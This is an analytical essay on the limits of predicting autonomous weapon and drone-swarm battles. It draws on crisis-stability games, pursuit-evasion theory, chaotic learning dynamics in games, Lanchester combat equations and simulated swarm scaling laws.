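The stronger case for holding fire is that a swarm may be able to absorb a loss. Schelling compared nuclear forces that an enemy could destroy in a first strike to the pistols of the Old West, where whoever shot first survived. If both gunmen were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain much by drawing first or need to react quickly to a false alarm. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a magazine article by Schelling, called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

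In the crisis game, suppose Blue keeps enough drones out of reach to reduce its loss from being struck while holding from 10 to 7. Striking now is then better than holding only if the chance of attack exceeds 2/3. Even if Red's machine strikes on false alarms, the chance of attack after a warning is 52 per cent, so Blue should hold. If the loss from being struck while holding is 6 or less, striking is never better than holding. Altmann and Sauer's scenario depends on swarms that would lose too much by waiting, and a state can reduce that loss by dispersing its drones or keeping some in reserve.

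Drones have a further advantage here because nobody dies when one is shot down. The Forge, an Australian military website, reports research by Erik Lin-Greenberg which found that militaries retaliate less aggressively for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. But the article concludes that drones make escalation more likely, partly because governments take more risks when no lives are at stake. It gives the example of Iran, which shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, apparently expecting little reaction. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. Drones may therefore make an attack both easier to forgive and more tempting to launch, and the crisis game cannot show which effect is larger.

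Horowitz thinks the outcome will depend on how confident states are that their forces can survive an attack, though he says there is very little evidence so far. More confident states have less reason to automate dangerously. If that is right, the states most likely to automate their response also have the most to lose by waiting, and so have the lowest thresholds for striking.

### Pursuit and interception

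Once a battle has started, the two sides' interests are often close to opposite. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the game is zero-sum, and each side's equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least a certain result, whatever the other side does.

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs applied game theory to pursuit and evasion in the 1950s. In what he called a differential game, each player steers continuously and differential equations describe the motion. One problem he studied was how to guard a target.

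Suppose an attacking drone is 8 km north of a radar site and a defending drone is 6 km east of the site. They fly at the same speed and can turn instantly. The attacker tries to get as close to the site as possible before being intercepted, and the defender tries to intercept it as far from the site as possible.

The points equally far from the two drones' starting positions form a line. The point on this line nearest the site is 1.4 km north-west of the site. In equilibrium, both drones fly straight to this point and meet there after flying 6.9 km each.

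Neither the attacker nor the defender can do better. Every earlier point on the attacker's path is closer to the attacker's starting position than to the defender's, so the defender cannot intercept the attacker sooner. The defender can fly the attacker's course reflected in the line, so if the attacker reaches the line, the defender reaches the same point at the same moment. The attacker therefore cannot cross the line, which comes no closer than 1.4 km to the site.

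Each side does worse if it flies the wrong course. If the attacker flies straight at the site, the defender can meet it 1.75 km from the site. If the defender flies straight to the site instead of to the meeting point, the attacker can get within 1 km of the site.

The 1.4 km bound therefore holds whatever software the attacker uses, as long as the defender can see the attacker and fly as fast.

With many drones on each side, the defenders also have to decide which drone should chase which attacker, and an exact solution is usually impractical to compute. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, looks for approximate equilibria instead. In its simulations, 10 to 16 defenders protect 4 to 8 sites from 8 to 12 attackers. The defenders' software predicts every drone's path and replaces the true equations of motion and payoffs with simpler ones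 that are accurate near those paths. It then solves the resulting game for a Nash equilibrium, follows the first part of the solution, and repeats the process from the new positions. The defenders' payoff is best when they end up close to an attacker and well lined up to hit it. The attackers' payoff is the opposite, except that each side also has a penalty for sharp turns.

Allen compared this method with two simpler ones. When each guard chased the nearest attacker, the guards intercepted 80 per cent of evasive attackers but stopped all of them in 15 per cent of battles. When the software first spread the guards across the attackers, they stopped every attacker in 94.6 per cent of battles. The game-theoretic method raised this to 96.8 per cent, or about 11 more successes in 500 battles. Against attackers that did not evade, the gain was smaller, from 95.8 to 96.6 per cent. Most of the improvement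 over the simplest method therefore came from spreading the guards across the attackers rather than from game theory.

The attackers in these simulations also could not see the guards, and the evasive ones made only one to three turns, at times chosen before the battle. The results therefore measure performance against scripted attackers, and Allen lists attackers that react to the guards as future work. The equilibrium method plans for such attackers, which is a reason to expect it to do well against them, but an approximate equilibrium does not carry the guarantee of an exact one. The simulated guards could also see every drone at all times, communicate without limit, and fly faster than any attacker.

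*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* finds the defenders' paths that give a valuable unit the best chance of survival. The attackers make no choices and follow fixed rules that pull them towards the unit and push them away from defenders. This is the right approach if the defenders know those rules and the attackers will not change them, but an enemy who learns of the plan can look for rules that defeat it.

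### Estimating payoffs by simulation

Nobody can write down the payoffs for a battle between two swarms with decoys, jammed radios and several types of drone, but empirical game-theoretic analysis can estimate them from simulated encounters. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of such work on auctions, markets, recreational games and cyber-security.

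An analyst first picks a few strategies for each player. A simulator runs every combination many times, and the average results go into a table of payoffs. The analyst finds an equilibrium of this table and then searches for a new strategy that would do better against it. If there is one, the analyst adds it to the table and repeats the process. In some recent versions, a neural network learns the new strategy by trial and error.

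Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers 30, 50 or 70 per cent of what the next item is worth to it. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination of these strategies. When all three bidders offered 30 per cent, each earned 51.5 on average. If only one switched, it earned 44.2 by offering 50 per cent and 28.9 by offering 70 per cent. It was therefore an equilibrium for all three to offer 30 per cent.

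Bidding 30 per cent was an equilibrium with three bidders but not with five. When all five bid 30 per cent, each earned 37.6, but a bidder who switched to 50 per cent earned 39.2. The most that any player can gain by switching is called the regret, and it rose from zero to 1.6 when the two extra bidders joined. An analyst who has found an equilibrium for small groups of drones therefore cannot assume that it holds for large ones.

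The number of possible combinations of tactics grows quickly with the number of drones. Ten drones that each choose among five tactics have almost ten million combinations. If the drones are interchangeable, only the number using each tactic matters, which reduces the total to 1,001. Two opposing swarms of this kind still have about a million combinations between them. Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less computation than finding one. If two commanders each have 20 programs to choose from, there are 400 pairings, but checking whether one pairing is an equilibrium requires evaluating only that pairing and the 38 others in which one commander switches programs.

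Analysts can also estimate the missing payoffs from nearby ones. Wellman and colleagues estimated the payoff from bidding 40 per cent by averaging the payoffs for 30 and 50 per cent. Their estimate was 47.9, while direct simulation gave 50.5. The error was small, but an estimate for swarms could be much less accurate if a critical transition, such as the one between scattering and milling, lay between the two known cases.

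The method has also helped to explain how programs from rival developers interact. Research teams each wrote their own agents for a series of trading competitions, and the 2003 contest was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting. An empirical game study later gave some insight into why. An analyst of opposing weapons, however, would need such an explanation before the weapons interacted.

The simulations also give the probability of each outcome for every pair of strategies, which may be useful even if neither side plays the equilibrium. But these probabilities are only as accurate as the simulator. The equilibrium is also limited to the strategies in the table. An equilibrium with zero regret among 20 programs can fail against a program outside that set, and an enemy has a strong incentive to find one.

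### Where equilibrium predictions fail

A prediction that allows both peace and war is of little use to a government in a crisis. Schelling found that when each side can observe the other's alertness and adjust to it, the outcome may depend on where they start and on chance shocks. When they cannot observe each other, each must guess which equilibrium the other has in mind. History or a clear public statement may help them guess correctly, but neither is part of the payoffs. Adding players can make matters worse, because two states have less reason to relax their warning systems if a third might attack.

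Governments also do not know each other's payoffs. Suppose Red privately expects to lose 5 rather than 2 by striking first, perhaps because its allies would desert it. Red should then strike only if the chance of attack exceeds 56 per cent, so it should hold after a warning even if Blue's machine strikes on false alarms. Blue does not know this, so it may still prepare for Red to strike. Simulation can estimate how many drones each side would lose, but not how much a government would mind losing them or being seen to start a war.

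The enemy's algorithm may be the hardest thing to discover. Schelling noted that one side may understand how the other's warning system works and still not know what instructions its operators have for interpreting the evidence. In an autonomous weapon, those instructions are code. In the crisis game with the original sensors, if Blue expects its own strike to come as a surprise, it should strike on a warning once it thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that Red's machine would do the same.

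Both sides might be better off if they agreed to make their machines slower to fire. But Schelling pointed out that such an agreement is hard to enforce, because neither side can see the other's instructions and the first evidence of cheating might be an attack. He suggested changing things that both sides can see, such as how vulnerable their forces are to surprise attack. The richer side might even pay to improve the other's warning system, if that made a mistaken attack less likely.

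An equilibrium also describes players who have already found their best strategies. Hastily written software may be far from an equilibrium, and software that learns from each encounter may never settle at one.

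## Limits on prediction when opponents learn

When each side changes its tactics in response to the other, a forecaster has to predict what each side will try next, how the other will respond, and whether they will ever stop adapting, which they may not do even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

### A learning rule, round by round

Many studies use a rule that keeps a running score for each move and plays the high-scoring moves more often. In the version used by Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, a player who now chooses move i with probability xᵢ(t) will next choose it with probability

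xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t)^(1−α) e^(βuᵢ(t)) / Z(t)

Here uᵢ(t) is the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current mix of moves, and Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The intensity of choice, β, sets how sharply the player reacts to differences in payoff. The memory loss, α, is the share of the old score that the player forgets each round.

Suppose Blue and Red play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Neither forgets anything, so α is 0. β is 2.77, so a move's weight doubles each round if its average payoff is 0.25 and halves if it is −0.25. Blue starts by playing rock half the time, and Red starts by playing all three moves equally often. The table gives the percentages of rock, paper and scissors.

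| Round | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 25, 25 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 2 | 50, 25, 25 | 29, 57, 14 |
| 3 | 14, 35, 51 | 19, 76, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 17, 82 | 46, 41, 13 |
| 5 | 0, 37, 63 | 92, 1, 6 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time. Red starts with this mix but leaves it because Blue is playing enough rock to make paper profitable. When Red moves to paper, Blue switches to scissors and Red then switches to rock. By round 5, Blue is moving towards paper.

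Forgetting counteracts the chase by making the probabilities more even. In this game, small departures from the equilibrium die away if (1 − α)² + β²/3 is less than 1, which never happens without forgetting. If β is 0.5, forgetting 5 per cent per round is enough, but if β is 2.77, even total forgetting is too little, because both players overreact to the latest round.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

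In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied players who never forget and who adjust in very small steps. They varied only the scores for a tie. When a tie scored zero for both players, their strategies moved in regular patterns without approaching the equilibrium. When one player gained 0.25 from each tie and the other lost 0.25, some starting points led to chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially.

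In one set of runs, the first player initially played rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 1 to 5 per cent, and scissors the rest. The learning was chaotic if the initial share of paper was 1, 2 or 3 per cent, and regular if it was 4 or 5 per cent. With ties worth 0.5, the 4 per cent start became chaotic too. The starting points of regular and chaotic paths are so closely mixed that a forecaster who knows both learning rules, but only the approximate starting point, may be unable to tell which kind of path will follow.

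Long-run average payoffs are easier to predict, because each player's average equals the equilibrium payoff even on a chaotic path. Results in individual rounds vary more. The match between average and equilibrium payoffs does not hold for all kinds of learning. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes agents with closely aligned interests who learn in fixed steps. Their learning can become chaotic, and they then do worse on average than at equilibrium.

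Sato and colleagues also give a reason to expect chaos between capable opponents. If one side learns in a regular pattern, the other can extrapolate and exploit it. The researchers conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos, since neither leaves anything to exploit. They did not prove this, but weapons developers would have a motive to look for patterns in an enemy's updates.

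### How often learning settles

To test whether rock-paper-scissors is a special case, Galla and Farmer generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player, and let both players learn by the rule above. The payoffs stayed fixed throughout each game.

Besides α and β, the outcome depended on Γ, the correlation between the two players' payoffs. It is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 when the payoffs are unrelated, and 1 when the players want the same thing. Players who forgot quickly usually settled at a single fixed point. Players with long memories and shared interests settled at one of a great many stable points, depending on where they started. If they had long memories but unrelated or moderately opposed interests, their play cycled or became chaotic. When the learning steps are small, α and β affect the outcome only through their ratio, α/β, so doubling both changes how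 fast the players learn but not where they end up.

Some of the chaos was so complicated that it was effectively random. An observer can predict simpler patterns by finding a past moment that resembles the present, but with many independent variables this takes more data than is practical to collect. In the most complicated case that Galla and Farmer illustrate, the probability of a move sometimes fell as low as 10⁻⁷² before the move came back in a burst. An intelligence analyst who saw an enemy tactic disappear like this would probably conclude that the enemy had abandoned it.

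A battle between two swarms is close to zero-sum, which favours stability. In a two-player zero-sum game with many moves and small learning steps, any forgetting is enough for learning to settle. A wider confrontation is less favourable to stability, because both governments may want to avoid a war while disagreeing about almost everything else.

More players make settling harder. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to p players. When the players' payoffs are unrelated, learning settles at a single stable point only if

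α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718 and the payoffs are scaled in a standard way. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 3.30 for five and 4.95 for ten. With three or more players, even a zero-sum game needs more than a minimal amount of forgetting. Sanders and colleagues derived the formula for games with an unlimited number of moves. Their simulations matched the theory well for two players with 50 moves each, but less well for five players with only four moves each, the most that their computers could handle.

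A "player" here is whoever decides how to adapt. If one office writes the software for a thousand drones, those drones count as one player. If every drone adjusts its own tactics, or several allies update their systems separately, there are more players and chaos is more likely.

An analyst can assess whether learning is likely to converge without simulating it. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) traced what happens when each player in turn switches to the best reply to the other's last move. The replies may reach an equilibrium or repeat in a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. The share of loops predicted how often six well-known learning rules failed to converge. In an earlier version of the study, it accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation. Loops were most common in complicated, competitive games. An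 analyst could apply this method to a table of payoffs from simulated battles, though it would give only the odds that learning fails to converge.

Other results are more hopeful. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, showed that in all but a small fraction of games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, best replies can lead to such an equilibrium from any starting point, and some simple learning rules are almost certain to reach one. This holds when there are many players relative to the number of moves. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) finds that when the number of moves grows instead, a fraction of games without such paths remains. Two militaries with many tactics to choose from are closer to the second case.

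### What the impossibility theorems prove

Random games give some idea of what is typical. Theorems can show what is possible in the worst case, which is very bad when opponents learn.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that learning in a game defined by a simple table of payoffs can imitate essentially any smooth system of equations, to any accuracy and for any length of time. As an example, they built a game with 11 moves in which the players' strategies follow the Lorenz equations, the standard illustration of the butterfly effect. A general theory of learning in games therefore cannot be simpler than a theory of all smooth motion.

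The proof assumes that learning is continuous with no forgetting, and that the two players have the same payoffs and start with the same strategy. Andrade and colleagues also choose the game to fit the behaviour they want, and that game may need a very large number of moves. They do not show that a game taken from a real conflict would behave this way.

The Lorenz game also shows that a common measure of performance, regret, can be a poor guide to future behaviour. A learner's regret is the gap between its average payoff and what the best single move would have earned on average over the same period. In this game, regret shrinks to zero while the strategies remain chaotic. A developer who monitored only regret would correctly conclude that the software was learning well, but could not infer what it would do next.

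Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that, in some games, no learning process in a very general class leads to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. The result addresses a common defence of the Nash equilibrium, that players will eventually reach it.

The proof uses a game with three moves for each player. Its equilibria form a closed loop, which has a hole, inside the set of all possible strategies, which has none. If every path led steadily to the loop, the process would be like pulling a rubber sheet onto its own rim without tearing it, which is impossible.

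The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The process is deterministic and continuous, so a small change in the current strategies makes only a small change in the next ones.
- Players who are at an equilibrium stay there.
- Convergence means that some quantity falls steadily along every path until the players reach an equilibrium, and is equal at all the equilibria on the loop.

The game is also degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, and almost any small change to them would break the loop. Milionis and colleagues show that every non-degenerate game has a process that converges, which picks one equilibrium and moves directly to it. They also extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria in a range of games that do not depend on exact coincidences. This extension assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium. In a 2022 version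 of the work, it covered approximations of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

Randomness avoids the theorem altogether. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Players can go straight to an equilibrium only if they know where one is. Every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one, but finding one is PPAD-complete even for two players. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution is guaranteed to exist at the end of a path, but the path may be exponentially long. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Computer scientists generally consider such a method unlikely but have not proved it impossible.

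This matters for prediction because we cannot rely on two commanders to play an equilibrium that neither can find. But PPAD-completeness concerns how much harder the hardest cases become as games grow. A computer can easily solve a game with 20 programs on each side, and fast methods exist for two-player zero-sum games of any reasonable size.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that computation is also the real obstacle to learning an equilibrium. They conjecture that no learning rule whose steps are easy to compute can lead to an equilibrium in every game, unless all PPAD problems are easy. They prove this for some kinds of rule but not in general, and explain why the usual proof methods may not be enough to settle the conjecture.

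### Games that do settle

Suitable learning rules are guaranteed to converge in several classes of game. Biggar and colleagues list two-player zero-sum games, two-player games in which one side has only two moves, and potential games, in which a single quantity captures every player's incentive to change strategy.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes learning rules whose latest strategy approaches an equilibrium from those for which only the average of all past strategies does. This matters for weapons because an enemy will face the latest version of the software, not the average of all versions so far.

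The crisis game from the previous section cannot produce chaos if both sides adjust continuously by the rule above without forgetting. Each side has only two moves, so two numbers describe the whole state, and a continuous process with two variables can only settle or cycle. When both sides start with the same probability of striking, that probability falls to zero if it starts below 1/3 and rises to one if it starts above. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the starting point.

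Real learners also have noisy information. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, found that persistent noise generally prevents learning from settling completely. In strongly monotone games, where incentives consistently pull the players towards one equilibrium, the players keep moving away from it but always return, and spend most of their time nearby. A forecaster could estimate how likely they are to be close to the equilibrium, but not predict their exact path, and in other games even that estimate can fail.

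### Learning in combat and between engagements

Most fielded autonomous weapons do not learn in combat, but their makers update them between engagements after studying what the enemy did, and the enemy's makers can do the same. These updates are a slower form of the same kind of learning. The learning rule may suit them better than it suits learning in combat, because Galla and Farmer assume that players meet many times between adjustments.

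How quickly prediction errors grow depends heavily on how often the opponents update their tactics. In the fastest chaotic case that Sato and colleagues report with ties worth 0.25, errors grow at a rate of 0.049 per unit of time, so an error takes about 94 units to grow a hundredfold. An update with β = 0.1 advances the game by 0.1 units, so this growth would take about 940 updates. That is 18 years at one update a week, but about a minute and a half for a swarm that adjusts its own tactics ten times a second. Stronger reactions would shorten both times, and a real contest would have different payoffs, but errors would still grow far more slowly with weekly updates than with split-second ones.

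For weapons that only their makers update, new tactics are therefore probably a bigger obstacle to prediction than chaos. All of these models fix the list of moves and the payoffs in advance, but an engineer can add a decoy or a sensor that changes both. An analyst who had correctly worked out how the old contest would develop would then have to start again.

When an enemy updates its weapons only between engagements, their software stays fixed from one update to the next. During that time an analyst can collect data on the weapons and estimate the odds of different responses, and those estimates stay useful until the next update. Weapons that learned in combat would have no such fixed periods, so their behaviour could change while the analyst was still measuring it.

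Bounds can still hold during learning if the developer sets them outside the part of the program that learns. Under the rule above, a move that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however chaotic the rest of the learning is. If firing first is not on a swarm's list of moves, the swarm cannot learn to do it by reweighting the others. But the developer could add that move in the next update, and the other side might not find out until the swarm used it.

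## Computer simulation of swarm battles

The games in the last two sections depend on payoffs, and the payoff of a battle depends largely on how many drones each side loses. Military analysts usually estimate these losses with combat models. The simplest model consists of two equations from the First World War, while newer ones simulate each drone separately. A small change in any model's assumptions about weapons and tactics can greatly change its predictions.

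### Lanchester's equations

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published his model in 1916. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red drones still flying, and let b and r be the rates at which a single Blue or Red drone destroys enemies. If every drone aims at an individual enemy, then

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

Each side loses drones in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) explains that bB² − rR² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, where B and R are the numbers of drones on the two sides and b and r are their effectiveness. Under this rule, called Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

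Suppose 100 Blue drones fight 60 identical Red ones. Since 100² − 60² is 80², Blue has 80 drones left when Red has none. If each drone destroys one enemy every ten minutes on average, the battle lasts about seven minutes. For Red to fight to a draw, each of its drones would have to be 2.8 times as effective as a Blue one. Blue would lose many more drones if it sent them in two successive groups of 50. Red would destroy the first group and have 33 drones left, and the second group would destroy those 33 and have 37 left.

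The result changes if the drones fire into an area without aiming, because losses then also depend on how many targets the area contains. In that case bB − rR stays constant (the linear law), and Blue finishes with 40 drones instead of 80. An analyst therefore has to know how each side picks its targets before choosing an equation. Fredlake and Wang (2008) complain in *EINSTein Goes to War*, a primer written for CNA, that many combat models use Lanchester's equations where the equations' assumptions do not hold.

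The equations also leave out chance. In a random version, each drone has a fixed probability of destroying an enemy in any short interval. If five drones fight three identical ones, the larger side always wins with four survivors under Lanchester's equations, but in the random version the smaller side wins 11 per cent of the time. At the same ratio, with 100 drones against 60, the smaller side wins less than once in a million battles. Chance averages out in large swarms, so if the model is right, large battles are easier to predict than small ones.

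Both versions need values for b and r, but there is little combat data from which to estimate them. Das, Sati and Gupta (2026), in *Aggregate Combat Modeling Using High-Resolution Simulation*, estimate them from a more detailed simulation of a tank battle, which calculates who can see whom and whether each shot hits. They record the time of every loss over many runs. If targets are always available, the rate is the number of enemies destroyed divided by the total time the shooters spent in action. For example, if ten drones fight for six minutes and the eight survivors fight for another five, they spend 100 drone-minutes in action, so five kills give a rate of 0.05 per minute. The equations can then approximate the detailed simulation's results much faster, but they also reproduce any mistakes in it.

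Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, point out that b and r also implicitly include the effects of command and manoeuvre, which are hard to estimate before a battle. They multiply each side's physical effectiveness by an organisational factor, which depends on how well a force's members synchronise and how far ahead of the enemy they are in the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. If two well-coordinated forces have the same weapons and one stays a twelfth of a cycle ahead, the leading force's factor is 0.75 and the other's is 0.25. Under the square law, 58 of the leading force's drones could then hold off 100 of the enemy's. Ahern and colleagues chose this formula rather than deriving it from measurements, so it illustrates how faster decisions might outweigh numbers but not how often they would.

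### Decisions that reverse the result

In Lanchester's model, the forces fight until one is gone. Real commanders call for reinforcements or withdraw, and a swarm's software could do the same when its losses pass some limit. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) added such decisions to a simple combat model and found that giving one side more troops could make it lose.

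In one combat model, when Blue starts with 450 troops, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red's starting force rises from 700 to 1,800. Nothing in the model is random, but a slightly larger force can stay above the threshold for calling reinforcements longer. Its reinforcements then arrive later, which changes when the other side calls for its own. Dewar and colleagues traced the reversals to chaos and showed that larger and more complex models can have the same problem.

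An analyst can smooth out most of the reversals by varying the inputs at random by a few per cent and counting how often Red wins. Red's estimated odds then mostly improve as its force grows, although the winner of any particular battle near the boundary remains uncertain. However, *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) found that the results can change substantially with where the analyst adds randomness and how much.

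### The first agent-based combat models

In the mid-1990s the US Marine Corps asked Andrew Ilachinski, a researcher at CNA, whether the science of complexity could help explain land combat. Ilachinski wrote ISAAC, an agent-based simulation, which models each agent separately so that group behaviour arises from their interactions. Each agent had a "personality", a set of numbers for how strongly it moved towards or away from friends and enemies. EINSTein was a more developed version of ISAAC. Pythagoras, another Marine Corps project, added rules that let agents change their behaviour or switch sides.

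These programs were kept simple so that analysts could run them many times. By contrast, a firefight in CASTFOREM, a detailed US Army model, took about as long to simulate as to fight. Detailed models could also be hard to check. When Fredlake and Wang obtained the manual for JCATS, another widely used model, its developers had not yet written eight of the 15 chapters on its algorithms, including the one on losses.

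*WISDOM-II* (Yang, Curtis and Abbass) reports that analysts using the simple models could not find out from the software why strange behaviour had emerged, or why the same set-up had produced different results. It also describes the models as very difficult to validate. In the same volume, the Australian defence scientist John Hall recommended using agent-based models to explore new concepts before a more detailed investigation, which is a more modest use than forecasting.

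### One curve for many battles

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have recently looked for laws like Lanchester's in simulated battles between drone swarms. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark and colleagues send a red swarm towards a valuable target, such as a ship, and a blue swarm to intercept it. Drones on the same side attract each other when they are 2 to 3 distance units apart and repel each other when closer. The blue drones head for the centre of the red swarm. The red drones head for the target but steer away from any blue drone within 6 units.

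Unlike the colliding swarms described earlier, these drones shoot, each at its nearest enemy. A drone's kill rate is highest at zero distance and falls smoothly, to about a third of the maximum at a distance equal to the weapon's "range" and to 5 per cent at twice that distance. At every time step the computer works out each drone's chance of surviving, draws a random number, and removes the drone if the number exceeds that chance. Once removed, a drone no longer shoots or affects how the others move.

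In one simulated battle between 40 red drones and 40 blue drones with identical weapons, red destroyed every blue drone and then the ship. Lanchester's equations would predict a draw. The red drones spread out and flew around the blue ones, which turned and chased them. Clark and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that only the red drones avoided the enemy. They do not think anyone could easily have predicted this advantage without running the simulation.

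Clark and colleagues used dimensional analysis, a method from physics, to find out how the result depends on the weapons. The share of red drones that survive is the same whether the researchers measure time in seconds or minutes, so it can depend only on quantities whose units cancel, such as red's fire rate divided by blue's. That reduced the 16 quantities in the problem to 13, most of which stayed fixed throughout. The researchers then guessed that only the ratio of the fire rates matters, and that the number of defenders required is proportional to the number of attackers. Dimensional analysis does not guarantee that either guess is right, but the simulations supported both.

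Whatever the weapons, the share of red drones that survived fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the blue swarm grew. Only the size at which this happened changed. Clark and colleagues therefore calculated an effective number of attackers for each set of weapons, and divided the number of defenders by it. Results from many different battles then fell close to a single curve. The effective number is roughly

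N_eff = A × N_a × (λ_a/λ_d)^0.6

where N_a is the actual number of attackers, and λ_a and λ_d are the attackers' and defenders' fire rates. A depends on the ranges of their weapons, R_a and R_d. When R_d/R_a is at least about 0.6,

A ≈ 5e^(−1.8R_d/R_a)

Doubling the number of attackers therefore doubles the number of defenders required, whereas doubling the attackers' rate of fire multiplies it by only about 1.5. The exponent on rate of fire is close to 0.5, its value under Lanchester's square law, rather than 1, its value under the linear law. Lanchester's equations don't include range, but here it affects A, which is 0.83 if the two sides' ranges are equal and 1.7 if the defenders' range is only 0.6 times the attackers'.

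When the defenders' range is very short, the formula for A no longer applies and the effective number of attackers rises sharply. Clark and colleagues put the increase at a factor of 10 to 100 in one passage and 100 to 1,000 in another. They suspect it is related to the distance at which red begins to steer away, which is 6 units. This is plausible because, under the weapon formula, a defender with a range of 4 still has 13 per cent of its maximum kill rate at that distance, but one with a range of 2 has only 0.3 per cent. The shorter-range defenders therefore chase enemies they can hardly ever hit, and adding more defenders helps little.

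### Sizing a defence

Clark and colleagues give the example of a planner who expects 50 attackers with a fire rate of 1 and a range of 6. The planner can defend with drone A, which has a fire rate of 2 and a range of 4, or drone B, which has a fire rate of 1 and a range of 6. They recommend about twice as many defenders as the effective number of attackers. That number is 49.7 against drone A and 41.3 against drone B, so the planner needs about 99 of drone A or 83 of drone B. Drone A is therefore the cheaper defence only if each one costs less than about 83 per cent of the price of a drone B.

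Once the simulations are complete, such a calculation takes seconds, which is faster than running a new set for every design. However, Clark and colleagues did not calculate error bounds for the exponent, so the answer is less precise than it looks. If the exponent were 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0.6, the planner would need about 107 or 93 of drone A, respectively. Drone A's ratio of ranges is also 0.67, not far above the point at which the formula for A begins to fail.

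The rule of twice the effective number is harder to accept. Clark and colleagues fitted their results to the curve

P = ½[1 − tanh(log(N_d/N_eff))]

where P is the share of attackers that survive and N_d is the number of defenders. If the logarithm is natural, as it is in MATLAB, the software they used, this simplifies to

P = 1/(1 + (N_d/N_eff)²)

With twice as many defenders as effective attackers, P is 1/5, so an average of 10 of the 50 attackers would survive. Clark and colleagues count the defence as a failure if even one survives. According to the curve, the planner would need seven defenders for each effective attacker to reduce the average to one survivor, which means about 350 of drone A or 290 of drone B.

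The simulated battles may have gone better for the defenders than the curve suggests. Clark and colleagues chose the curve for its general shape, and say that any function falling from 1 to 0 would have worked as well. That is true for locating the middle of the drop, but a defender who has to stop every attacker needs to know about the end of the drop. An average also does not show how often the defence fails. An average of two survivors out of 50 attackers could mean that two get through every time, or that all 50 get through in one battle out of 25. Each result is an average over only five starting arrangements, and Clark and colleagues leave the variation between battles to future work.

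The laws also change with the swarm's software. In a second set of simulations, underwater drones search an area while some of them break down or are lost to an enemy. Drones that share their findings with their neighbours can cover nearly the whole area once the swarm reaches a certain effective size. Without communication, the swarm needs about three times the effective size to cover 20 per cent of the area, and about ten times to cover 80 per cent. An analyst could not account for jammed radios by multiplying the swarm's size by a constant, because the increase needed depends on how much of the area the swarm has to cover.

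In a third set of simulations, defenders chase attackers that scatter in random directions. With one pursuit program, the number of defenders required grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of attackers, so eight times as many attackers require four times as many defenders. When the researchers optimised the defenders' paths instead, the power was closer to one-third, so eight times as many attackers would require about twice as many defenders. They call this result preliminary. If it holds, estimating an enemy swarm's strength from the number of drones and their weapons, without accounting for the program that controls them, could be very inaccurate.

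### Ghost herding

In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton and colleagues found that a seemingly minor shortcut can make a defence look far stronger than it is. This is the study described earlier that searches for the defenders' best paths, and it shares two authors with the scaling study. Because the attackers steer away from nearby defenders, the defenders can protect the ship both by shooting attackers and by herding them off course.

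The search has to compare many possible paths. Random losses make this very slow, because 50 attackers and 50 defenders have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of survivors. A common shortcut is to give each drone a probability of being alive and reduce it steadily while the drone is under fire. The calculation then involves no chance, so each set of paths has a single result.

In the simplest version, a drone's probability of being alive affects how much damage it does but not how the other drones move. A defender with a 1 per cent chance of being alive hardly shoots at all, yet attackers still swerve to avoid it as if it were intact. When the computer searches for the best paths, it exploits this error by placing defenders where they will almost certainly be destroyed but will still turn the attackers away. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding".

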